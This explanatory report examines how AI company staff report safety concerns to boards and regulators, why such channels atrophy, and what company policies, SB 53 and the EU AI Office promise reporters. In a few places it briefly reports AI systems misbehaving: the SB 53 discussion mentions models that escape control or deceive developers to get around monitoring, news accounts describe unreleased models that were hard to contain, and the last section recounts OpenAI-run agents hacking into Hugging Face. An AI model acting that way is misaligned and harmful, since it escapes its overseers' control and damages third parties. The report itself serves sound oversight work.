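# Why reporting channels from AI company staff to boards and regulators fall out of use, and what keeps them working

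## What a reporting channel is and how one can fall out of use

A reporting channel is a defined route for employees to tell someone with authority about danger or wrongdoing. Hospitals, airlines, banks and government agencies have had such channels for decades, and companies that build the most capable AI systems now have them too. For example, Microsoft lets employees report concerns about its safety framework for advanced models, anonymously if they wish, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). California's SB 53, a 2025 law on such models, protects some safety staff who report. Some channels stay inside the company (internal reporting), and others lead to a government body or another outsider (external reporting). Either way, a serious report should reach an overseer, meaning a board of directors, board committee or regulator with authority over management's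 decisions.

A reporting channel can exist for years without working. The hotline is still connected and the policy is still on the intranet, but staff have stopped calling, or their reports get no further than a compliance manager's queue. A channel atrophies when it still formally exists but, over time, fewer people use it, fewer reports reach the overseer, or fewer lead to action. Boards have trouble noticing atrophy because its main symptom is a lack of reports, which is also what they would expect from a company with nothing to report.

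### One concern, six steps

ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), an international guideline, divides the handling of a report into receiving, assessing, addressing and concluding. All four steps happen after someone has spoken up, so an explanation of why people stop using a channel has to start earlier, when someone first has a concern.

Suppose an AI company's own safety policy requires it to test, before any launch, whether the new model can break into a computer network without human help. Two days after one launch, an engineer looking for something else opens the folder of test results and finds none for that test.

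The first step is noticing a problem. The engineer has to know that the policy requires the test to recognize that the empty folder is a problem. Sometimes there is little to notice. In *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, the Delaware judge Zurn (2026) recounted how a Boeing 737 lost a door plug, a panel in the side of the cabin, at 15,000 feet in January 2024. Factory workers had removed the plug's four bolts to allow a repair and closed it again without them. They didn't record the removal or carry out a quality inspection, so their colleagues had no paperwork to question.

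Next the engineer decides whether to report. She may think a report will change nothing, a belief researchers call futility. She may also fear retaliation, which is harm done to her for reporting, from exclusion from meetings to dismissal.

If she writes to the compliance address, someone there triages the report, deciding who sees it and how urgently. A compliance officer who usually handles expense claims and harassment may not recognise a missing cyber test as serious, and may forward her message as feedback to the product team that skipped the test.

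A report that gets through triage still needs escalation, which means someone has to pass it to a person with more authority. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside AI companies, proposes that serious findings go first to a designated senior employee, then to an independent oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government body. An employee's report could follow the same path. At any step, someone can decide that the matter is being handled and not pass the report on.

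In the fifth step, action, someone with the power to act finds out whether the test took place and, if it did not, orders it or withdraws the model. The next step is feedback to the reporter, which means telling the engineer what the inquiry found and what the company did. This step is easy to drop once the case is closed, but an engineer who hears nothing cannot tell whether the company fixed the problem or ignored her report. The next time she finds an empty folder, she may not report it, and colleagues who heard her story may stay silent too.

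| Step that fails | What the engineer knows | What the board sees |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Nothing is wrong | No report |
| Deciding to report | A test is missing; she keeps it to herself | No report |
| Triage | She got an automatic acknowledgement | No report, or one more item in a total |
| Escalation | A manager has her report | No report, or a mild line in a quarterly summary |
| Action | Nothing has changed | An item that stays open, or one that management calls resolved |
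| Feedback | Nothing, whatever the company did | A closed case, and fewer reports the year after |

If any of the first four steps fails, the board may receive no report, just as it would receive none if the team had run the test and filed the result properly.

Boeing's directors faced this ambiguity. After two crashes in 2018 and 2019, the company set up a programme called Speak Up, through which employees could report unsafe practices confidentially. According to the record that Zurn reviewed, directors learned from a safety update on December 7, 2023 that Speak Up reports had fallen compared with 2022. The door plug blew out less than a month later. The fall could mean that the factories had become safer or that workers had lost faith in the programme. The board also knew that Boeing had come out of the pandemic with a new and inexperienced workforce, which might have noticed fewer problems.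 The shareholders who sued the directors also described retaliation against whistleblowers, but they did not allege that the board knew of those cases. Zurn dismissed the suit in August 2026 without deciding what the fall in reports meant. The accident does not settle the question either, because the missing bolts are not evidence that anyone had a concern and failed to report it.

### Three forms of atrophy

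In disuse, staff stop noticing problems, or notice them but stop reporting them. In neglect, the people who run the channel leave the inbox unread for weeks, don't fill a post after someone leaves, leave cases open, or don't reply to reports. In filtering, people receive and handle reports, but each layer of management drops or softens some of the content before passing it up, until the version that reaches the overseer no longer sounds alarming.

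A manager can filter reports without bad intent, for example by leaving most of them out when forty have to fit on one slide. This is a problem because management, which chooses what the board reads, is often the subject of the reports. The law firm Holland & Knight warned directors in *Recent Delaware Decision Highlights Heightened Board Oversight Requirements in Caremark Cases* (2021) that courts may give a company no credit for a reporting system that senior management curates, or whose information does not regularly reach the board.

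Disuse, filtering and neglect need different remedies, so it matters which one a company has. A poster campaign for the hotline might help against disuse, but it does nothing about filtering. If the problem is neglect, the campaign makes things worse, because more people will write in and hear nothing. One problem can also lead to another. Staff who see a channel neglected for long enough stop using it, and the handlers can then cite the empty inbox as proof that all is well.

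A channel can atrophy only if it once worked, or at least could have, and some never could. In an earlier suit over the two crashes, shareholders alleged that Boeing's main internal process for safety reports, its Safety Review Board, had no link to the board of directors, and that the directors had no means of receiving internal complaints about airplane safety, according to Casebriefsco's summary of the 2021 ruling, *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. Boeing also had no protocol requiring management to submit safety reports "on a consistent and mandatory basis", in the court's words as quoted by JD Supra, a legal publisher. On those facts, a worker's warning could never have reached the directors through that process. Fixing that requires a new design, and the settlement of the suit provided for a board committee for aerospace safety and a safety organisation that reports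 to it. A fall in reports, like the one in 2023, raises the question of atrophy only when such a route exists.

### The main types of channel

The most ordinary channel is the line manager. Telling a manager is quick, and the manager usually understands the work. But a conversation leaves no record unless somebody makes one, and this route is useless when the manager ordered whatever is being reported. A hotline is a telephone line or web form, often run by an outside firm, that takes reports from anyone in the company and usually allows anonymity. The people who receive the reports may know nothing about the technology. Some companies name a designated officer, such as a head of compliance or safety, whose job includes receiving reports. How well this works depends largely on whether the officer can reach the board without going through the chief executive.

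An ombuds office is confidential, impartial and informal. It helps staff raise problems and tells leaders about patterns, but it does not decide cases. An engineer could go there to think through her options before committing to anything. An incident-reporting system, common in hospitals and aviation, collects accidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). Its purpose is learning, so a reporter does not need to accuse anyone. The last channel is the regulator's inbox, which is outside the company, and a reporter who uses it usually depends on a statute for protection.

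These routes differ in how much they reveal about the person who uses them. ISO distinguishes open reports from confidential ones, where the recipient knows the reporter's name but does not disclose it, and from anonymous ones, where nobody knows the name. In a small safety team, leaving out the name can offer little protection. If only four people had access to the results folder, a report based on its contents must have come through one of them.

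### Misconduct and disagreement about risk

Suppose the launch lead tells the engineer that the team ran the test six weeks earlier on a nearly identical version of the model and saw no reason to repeat it. They now agree on the facts, but two competent people can still disagree in good faith about whether the old result carries over to the new model. Reporting a disputed technical risk like this differs from reporting misconduct, because the engineer can argue that the decision is dangerous without alleging that anyone broke a rule or hid something.

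Hotlines suit complaints about misconduct, such as a test that was never run, because an investigator can find out whether the test took place and mark the complaint as substantiated or not. If a complaint is instead about whether a six-week-old test result is good enough, the investigator isn't able to judge that and may close the case as unsubstantiated even though nobody with the right expertise has looked at it.

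The law also tends to favour reports of lawbreaking over reports of other risks. ISO defines wrongdoing as acts or omissions that can cause harm, including future harm, but many whistleblower statutes are narrower. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that such protections often centre on violations of law, while a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety protocol may break no law, which is almost exactly the invented engineer's case. Zurn drew a related distinction between legal risk and business risk under the company law of Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate. Directors may not knowingly let the company break the law, but courts defer to them on how much ordinary business risk to accept. A board therefore has a stronger legal reason to answer a report of lawbreaking than a report that a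 lawful launch is unwise.

Disagreements call for another kind of procedure. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a proposal for a hypothetical US government programme to build AI at or above human level, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) separates reporting mechanisms, which make leaders aware of dissent but place little obligation on them to respond, from resolution mechanisms, which try to settle the disagreement. Her main model is the Differing Professional Opinions process at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in which a panel of three reviews an employee's technical objection. Ideally, the panel's members know the subject and sit outside the employee's chain of command. A surrogate can speak for an employee who wants to stay anonymous, and the employee can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse notes, however, that fear of retaliation has often kept staff from using government dissent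 channels.

### Why overseers of AI companies depend on staff

When a company releases an AI model, users complain about it, researchers probe it, and competitors and journalists look for flaws. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that a model used only inside the company generates no such signals. Governments cannot reliably tell which systems a company runs internally, what those systems can do, or whether staff follow the stated safety protocols. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular, because governments need this information to oversee companies but could compel its disclosure only through oversight. They contrast this with nuclear power, where the regulator keeps inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

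Much of what AI companies do now happens out of public view. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult to contain or control in internal tests. Three months earlier, Axios described one such model in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reporting that Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding and data generation and that the company had no plans to release it. This may well continue. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release.

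Employees are the people who know about AI companies' systems. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". All three had just lost their jobs at OpenAI and had a case to make, but Hastings-Woodhouse, who had no such stake, also expects technical teams to learn of new risks first. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 open letter from current and former staff of AI companies, said the companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew with governments, as quoted in The Decoder.

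Those obligations have since grown. Under SB 53, companies must send the state confidential risk summaries and report incidents within 15 days. But the company writes the summaries, and Kwon and Casper find no independent mechanism for verifying them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues for fuller disclosure, with the sensitive details going to regulators and trusted third parties. Evaluators embedded in the companies would provide another source of information, though such arrangements are voluntary for now. A board is better placed than a regulator because it can ask management for any document, but it has to know what to ask for. In the invented case, the engineer is the one who knows the folder exists.

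Outsiders can seldom observe how well the channels inside AI companies work either, so most of the evidence on how channels fall out of use comes from other fields. There are few AI cases, and many of the accounts come from people in a dispute. Theories of why employees stay silent rest largely on employees' own accounts. Hotline statistics omit concerns that nobody reported. Hospital studies can compare reports with the harm in patients' records, but hospitals see the same kinds of accident repeatedly, and an AI company may not. Experiments can isolate a cause, but usually in short, low-stakes settings. Evaluations of ombuds offices rely on the offices' own records and on people who chose to visit. The long records of regulators' channels come from channels that survived.

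## What AI companies' policies and the law promise staff who report

The engineer with the empty results folder could look up what her employer has promised to do with her report. OpenAI and Anthropic have published at least part of their policies, California law imposes several duties, and the European Union runs its own channel for reports. These sources differ a great deal in how much they promise about what happens to a report after she sends it.

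### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI (2026) makes its promises in its Raising Concerns Policy, dated January 12, 2026, which its website still presented as current in July. The policy covers employees, interns and contract staff, and has separate processes for misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct is conduct that violates the law or company policy, or that endangers health and safety at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society.

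OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in the ordinary course of work, for example in research discussions or launch meetings, because judging these concerns takes a lot of context. Employees who are uncomfortable doing that, or who think an issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team at any time or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting service that Compliance manages. When announcing the new policy, OpenAI (2026) said the line dated from April 2024.

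Compliance then reviews the concern with people who know the subject. They ask whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. If Compliance is satisfied, the matter can end there. Compliance may also take it to senior leaders, to the Safety Advisory Group, which assesses the safety of planned launches, or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, that committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee is the only overseer on this route, but no type of safety concern goes to it automatically, and Compliance decides whether to refer a concern to it.

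OpenAI says its review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation. An informal review suits good-faith disagreements about risk, but it lacks protections that the misconduct process has. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, confirms that the team handling it has no conflict of interest, and gives an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. In some cases, including those about retaliation, it may check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation. For a safety concern, it promises to tell the reporter when the review has ended, but gives no date, and to communicate the outcome "to the extent appropriate".

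The engineer's empty folder could be handled on either track. Intentionally violating a company policy on testing counts as misconduct, but noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks from its models, counts as an AI safety concern. The difference is intent, which she can't infer from an empty folder. Someone in Compliance has to choose a track, and the 30-day deadline depends on that choice.

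Dissenters at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have a review panel and can appeal. In its policy, OpenAI offers neither and warns staff that a review may not resolve every concern to their complete satisfaction.

OpenAI has also changed what it promises about anonymity. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) prohibited staff from trying to identify anyone who used the Integrity Line anonymously. The 2026 text does not include that sentence. OpenAI now assures staff that it cannot access the metadata of an anonymous report and that it will respect a request for anonymity. This is a weaker promise than the 2024 one for someone in a small team, because the contents of her report may identify her.

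OpenAI staff can still report to government bodies without telling the company first, but they have less freedom to talk to other outsiders. The company still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. When it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, it cited the handling of sensitive information, a reason they dispute.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, had reviewed the three-page 2024 policy with outside experts and sent OpenAI its recommendations. The review also used the AI Safety Index, a scorecard of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, to compare the policy with reported practice. In a preliminary assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new policy meets 8 of its 13 recommendations in whole or in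 part, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI called it the most comprehensive policy that any leading AI company had published. OpenAI told AIWI that the revision was already under way when the feedback arrived, so the score does not measure AIWI's influence. The score may also be slightly too high, because AIWI counts the new deadlines as an improvement without mentioning that they apply only to misconduct.

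Most of the gaps AIWI lists concern what happens after a report. A reporter who disagrees with the outcome has no appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. It is unclear how independent Compliance is of the legal department, human resources and executives. OpenAI promises to ask for consent before disclosing a reporter's identity, but only in the appendix for EU countries. AIWI also found no binding language that would make the ban on retaliation enforceable beyond existing statutes, and no assurance that OpenAI won't invoke attorney-client privilege over its handling of a report.

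OpenAI's policy doesn't mention monitoring the channel, performance indicators, or regular reports on its use to the board, staff or public. This is the policy's most important gap for preventing the channel from falling out of use. AIWI says OpenAI may do some of this without writing it down, but the policy doesn't require anyone to check whether staff have stopped reporting.

### Anthropic's narrower channel

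Anthropic's published reporting policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to procedures for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Anthropic had not published its policies on other misconduct by December 2025, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

Anthropic's reporting policy has had two versions. Under the first, from December 2025, staff reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the scaling policy, or to Anthropic's President if the report was about that officer. They could report anonymously through an outside vendor's software. Anthropic released a revision internally in February 2026 and posted it on March 24, according to its log of updates (Anthropic, 2026). The revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something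 might be a violation. For example, an engineer who isn't sure that a missing test breaks the policy can ask before accusing anyone.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated July 8, 2026, makes the broader commitments. Staff can choose who receives their report, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not answer to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and to document each report and its findings. The board receives quarterly updates on reports, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. The change log for version 3.4 lists no change to these terms, so they probably predate that version.

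The December policy named Anthropic's President as the recipient of complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer, and version 3.4 requires the recipient to be a board member. The two texts are compatible because the President, Daniela Amodei, has also been a director, so Anthropic can keep its promise without any outside director seeing the report. The chief executive and the officer approve the company's risk assessments together, so a complaint about the officer may also be a complaint about a decision the chief executive made. An employee making such a complaint might well want a recipient who works for neither of them.

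Anthropic's quarterly updates to the board cover all reports, whether substantiated or not. Even if an investigator closed a disputed technical risk as unsubstantiated, the board would learn that the dispute existed. Anthropic does not commit to passing on the reports themselves, so how much else the board would learn depends on the people who write the update.

A channel for reporting noncompliance also needs rules clear enough that staff can tell when one is broken. Anthropic now considers a fixed list of required safeguards for future models too rigid, and prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should make about its risks. That may be better risk management, but it probably leaves fewer clear breaches to report, because an employee can more easily check whether a listed safeguard exists than whether an argument is strong enough. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one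 of the people who may receive a report of a breach, also interprets the policy and so helps decide what counts as a breach.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and the safeguards in place. Before version 3.4, all staff with regular clearance were to receive the unredacted text. Anthropic now promises that text to at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version to everyone with regular clearance. It explains that some information is both material to the risk assessment and sensitive enough to need tighter limits on access, especially as the company grows.

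This may shrink the group able to notice a breach, although there is no direct evidence that it has. To see that a safeguard doesn't work as described, an employee has to compare the description with what she sees at work, and she can't do that if her copy omits the description. The redactions would fall on material that Anthropic itself considers important to the assessment, and a fixed minimum of 200 readers becomes a smaller share of the staff as the company grows. Still, the redactions may be few, and 200 people is a sizeable readership.

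Anthropic must commission an external review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out too much for outsiders to judge the risk. Employees who have seen the full text can object if they think the public version omits too much, and Anthropic relies on them as another check.

Anthropic does provide for some checks on its reporting channel. About once a year, it will commission a third party to review whether it followed the main procedural commitments in its scaling policy. Its December 2025 reporting policy also promised ongoing monitoring and reviews, which AIWI described as a first among leading AI companies. AIWI also wants companies to track and publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous and how often retaliation follows. Anthropic had already shared some information about use of its channel, but only informally, in a review with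 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### What the other companies disclose

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies when AIWI checked in January 2026. A month earlier, AIWI had said that some of the companies without a published policy might have released parts of one. Microsoft has disclosed its anonymous route for reporting safety concerns. AIWI thinks the unpublished systems are unlikely to be stronger than OpenAI's. This is a reasonable guess, because a company with a good policy has little reason to hide it.

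Google and xAI do have some obligations to their staff. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for employees of AI companies, lists both as signatories of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, along with OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies can follow this code to comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must maintain channels for concerns and tell their workers about their whistleblower protection policy every year. They must also make the policy readily available to workers, but they can do this on an internal site instead of publishing it. Meta declined to sign, so it must demonstrate compliance by other means.

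### SB 53 in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which it calls large frontier developers. An employee's protection under the law depends on her job and on whether she is reporting a violation or a danger.

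California already protected employees who reported violations of the law, either to the government or to someone in the company with authority to act. SB 53 made more conduct a violation by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and avoid materially false statements about their compliance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had pointed out a gap between breaching a safety protocol and breaking the law, and SB 53 helps the engineer by narrowing it. A large developer that skips a test required by its published framework now violates state law, and any California employee with reasonable cause to believe this has happened can report it with protection. At OpenAI, the violation might also move the engineer's report to the faster track, because the company treats violations of law as misconduct whether or not they were intentional.

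Suppose instead that the team relied on the six-week-old result and the framework allowed it. The engineer may still think the launch is dangerous, but she has no violation to report. For such dangers, SB 53 protects only covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include injuries caused by a model that has escaped control, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. She can then report it to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

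Large developers must also provide an internal process for covered employees to report anonymously. An employee can use it if she believes in good faith that such a danger exists or that the company has violated the law's transparency rules. The company must then update her monthly on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken in response.

At least once a quarter, the company must share "the disclosures and responses" with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. On a plain reading, directors should see what employees wrote and how the company answered, not just a count of reports. That would make this rule a stronger guard against filtering than Anthropic's quarterly updates or anything else in these texts. But the statute doesn't define sharing, so a company could argue that a summary is enough.

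The law also requires developers to give covered employees clear notice of these rights. A developer can do this by keeping a notice posted in its workplaces and giving equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or by writing to every covered employee once a year and making sure each one acknowledges the letter.

AIWI found no commitment to the monthly updates, the quarterly sharing or the yearly notice in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI must meet these legal duties even if its policy omits them, but a covered employee who has read only the policy won't know that she is owed a monthly update, and so won't know to complain if none arrives. OpenAI does go beyond the statute in one respect, by opening its anonymous line to all personnel, where SB 53 requires such a process only for covered employees.

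If a covered employee sues for retaliation and shows that her report contributed to the company's action against her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. She can ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. If she wins, the judge may award her attorney's fees.

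From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must report each year to the Legislature and the Governor, giving anonymised, aggregated information about the reports that covered employees have sent to the state. This should give outsiders some indication of how much staff use at least one channel, though it won't include concerns that stayed inside a company. The Attorney General must also leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality or a company's trade secrets, so the first report may contain very little if only a few people have used the channel.

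The most detailed criticism comes from *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* by LawAI, a legal research organisation. LawAI welcomes the wider range of reportable issues but thinks the bar for reporting a danger is too high. A catastrophic risk has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. LawAI shortens the first part to fifty deaths, which overstates the bar because serious injuries also count. Its objection still holds, because an engineer can seldom estimate how many people a new capability might hurt, and she may stay silent if she isn't sure the number is large enough. New York law, by contrast, protects employees who report a risk of significant harm to even one person.

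The danger must also take one of three forms: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it escapes control. This definition covers a missing test of whether a model can break into networks on its own, but not a missing test of how much it helps human hackers, however much damage they could do.

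LawAI also criticises the law for leaving some people exposed. It doesn't protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. It is unclear who counts as a covered employee; the term might include only a few members of a safety team, or everyone who works on information security. The law doesn't explicitly bar a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, and if only covered employees may use the channel, the company has fewer people to suspect. An employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation, so she could use the channel as intended and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company found out who she was and punished her.

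The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating and up to $1 million for each breach of the law's transparency rules. A $10,000 fine won't deter a company with revenue above $500 million, though an employee's own lawsuit might. LawAI also points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company's conduct is dangerous but lawful. A report about such conduct could therefore reach an overseer without leading to any action.

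### Federal law and the case for going outside

Outside California, employees have less protection, and one federal rule gives them a reason to bypass their company. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law on financial regulation, protects people who report violations of securities law. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the act's protection against retaliation does not cover people who report internally unless they have also reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AIWI tells AI company staff about this ruling and recommends that they consult an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern. It also shares the National Whistleblower Center's advice to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by a company's lawyers, who have to act in the company's interest.

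In support, AIWI cites research finding that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure alone exaggerates the danger of reporting internally, because most whistleblowers start there. In its earlier article on Anthropic, AIWI said that 75% of whistleblowers in successful SEC cases in 2021 had first reported internally, compared with 95% in retaliation cases that the SEC had documented. The difference suggests that reporting internally carries more risk, although the two figures describe different groups of people. Part of the reason may be that a company can retaliate only against whistleblowers it knows about.

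The advice can contribute to the disuse of channels to the board, whether or not it is right for the individual. Employees who know the law best have the most reason to take a concern to a lawyer or regulator first, so the board may never hear from them.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees who raise AI safety concerns that existing statutes don't cover. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and Congress had not enacted it as of AIWI's January 2026 review.

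### The EU AI Office's inbox

In November 2025 the European Commission launched a whistleblower tool for reporting violations of the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, runs the tool. Employees, contractors, shareholders and anyone else with a professional connection to such a provider can use it. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. The tool is the only one of the Office's three complaint routes that accepts anonymous reports, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. AIWI advises insiders that they do not need definite proof of a violation to make a report.

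*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists the deadlines the AI Office has set itself for responding to reports. The Office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells the reporter within fourteen whether it has the authority to handle the case. It reports back on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. This is slower than SB 53's monthly updates, but the early answer about authority is valuable because an employee who has written to the wrong body finds out in about three weeks and can try another.

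For the tool's first eight months, the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which prohibits retaliation, did not automatically cover reports about the AI Act, and the Office's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect. Both were due to change on August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers postponed other parts of the Act that summer but kept the enforcement powers on schedule, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. PPC Land likewise reports that the Act became generally applicable on that date. Neither account mentions the directive, but it is fairly safe to infer that whistleblower protection for these reports began then too.

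Kodama and Chen describe that protection as enforceable for employees whose contracts fall under EU law, which leaves out most people at a company in San Francisco. An engineer there can write to the AI Office, but SB 53 does not name foreign regulators among those to whom a covered employee can safely report a danger. She would have to rely largely on her employer's promises. Signatories of the Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against people who give competent authorities information about systemic risks, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe it is true.

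### Which promises work against atrophy

A company can open a reporting channel with a single decision. Staff need a hotline, the option of anonymity, permission to contact a regulator and a ban on retaliation before they can use the channel, but all of these can remain in force while nobody uses it. A promise helps keep a channel in use only if it makes something happen repeatedly and somebody can notice when that stops.

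| Promise | Who makes it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reporting | OpenAI, Anthropic, SB 53, EU AI Office | Opens a channel |
| No retaliation | OpenAI, Anthropic, SB 53, EU directive | Opens a channel |
| A choice of recipients | OpenAI (misconduct), Anthropic | Opens a way around a blocked recipient |
| Regular notice to staff | SB 53, EU Code of Practice | Works against disuse |
| Updates or feedback by a deadline | SB 53, EU AI Office, OpenAI (misconduct only) | Works against neglect |
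| Quarterly information for the board | SB 53, Anthropic | Works against filtering |
| Yearly outside review of procedures | Anthropic | Could reveal neglect or filtering |
| Yearly report by the Attorney General | SB 53 | Could reveal disuse of the state's channel |

OpenAI's process for AI safety concerns includes none of the commitments in the lower half of the table, so a safety employee there relies on SB 53 to guarantee that she gets regular updates and that directors learn of her report. Anthropic promises more to its board than to the person who reported, since its scaling policy does not commit to telling her what the investigation found.

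Even the recurring promises depend on someone noticing when a company breaks them. A covered employee will notice if her monthly update doesn't arrive, but she may have to give up her anonymity to enforce her right to it. Directors may not notice if someone withholds reports, because SB 53 entitles them to see each quarter's disclosures but does not require the company to tell them when there were none.

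## What has happened when AI company staff raised concerns

Outsiders seldom hear about safety concerns that a company handles well. Most of the public cases at AI companies ended in a dispute, and nearly all come from OpenAI. They show how a report can fail, but not how often reports fail or whether OpenAI handles them worse than its rivals do.

### Disputes at OpenAI in 2024

In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back vested equity, promised not to, and changed its exit documents. In July, whistleblowers said they had complained to the SEC that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not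 silencing staff* (2024).

Such agreements do not prevent employees from using an internal hotline, but they can discourage it. An employee who has much of her pay in equity and expects to leave within a few years has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever will write her exit agreement.

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* followed in June. Eleven of its signatories were current or former OpenAI staff and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The signatories argued that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Their requests included an anonymous process for current and former staff to raise concerns about risk with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.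 Because all three recipients are outside management, no single manager could hold a report back. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a policy that offers one anonymous route to all three.

Platformer criticised the signatories for giving few details about what had gone wrong. They could reply that their confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the signatories had tried OpenAI's internal channels first, or what those channels were. In the *Letter to OpenAI* from Senator Schatz's office, senators pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to provide whistleblower channels, and asked whether OpenAI had any of its own and who those channels reported to.

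In at least one case that spring, a concern apparently did reach the board. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had shared a memo about weaknesses in OpenAI's security with board members before the company fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). He also said OpenAI told him that he was fired rather than warned because of the memo. If so, the company punished him for informing its own board, as the commentary *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* argues. OpenAI later denied that it fired him over his security concerns. Nobody outside the company has settled who is right, but colleagues who believed Aschenbrenner would have concluded that writing to the board was dangerous.

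### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI hacked into the software company Hugging Face. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, took this account from a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the lawmakers took it from The New York Times.

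If the account is accurate, most of the steps worked. Two people noticed a problem, decided to speak, reached executives and got an answer. The process failed at the action step because the people who could have changed the monitoring put speed first. More publicity for the hotline would not have helped, but a route past the executives might have if the directors had taken a different view. It isn't known whether any director heard the warning. If none did, the executives were the final judges of a complaint about their own priorities. If the directors did know and agreed with the executives, the two employees had failed to persuade either group.

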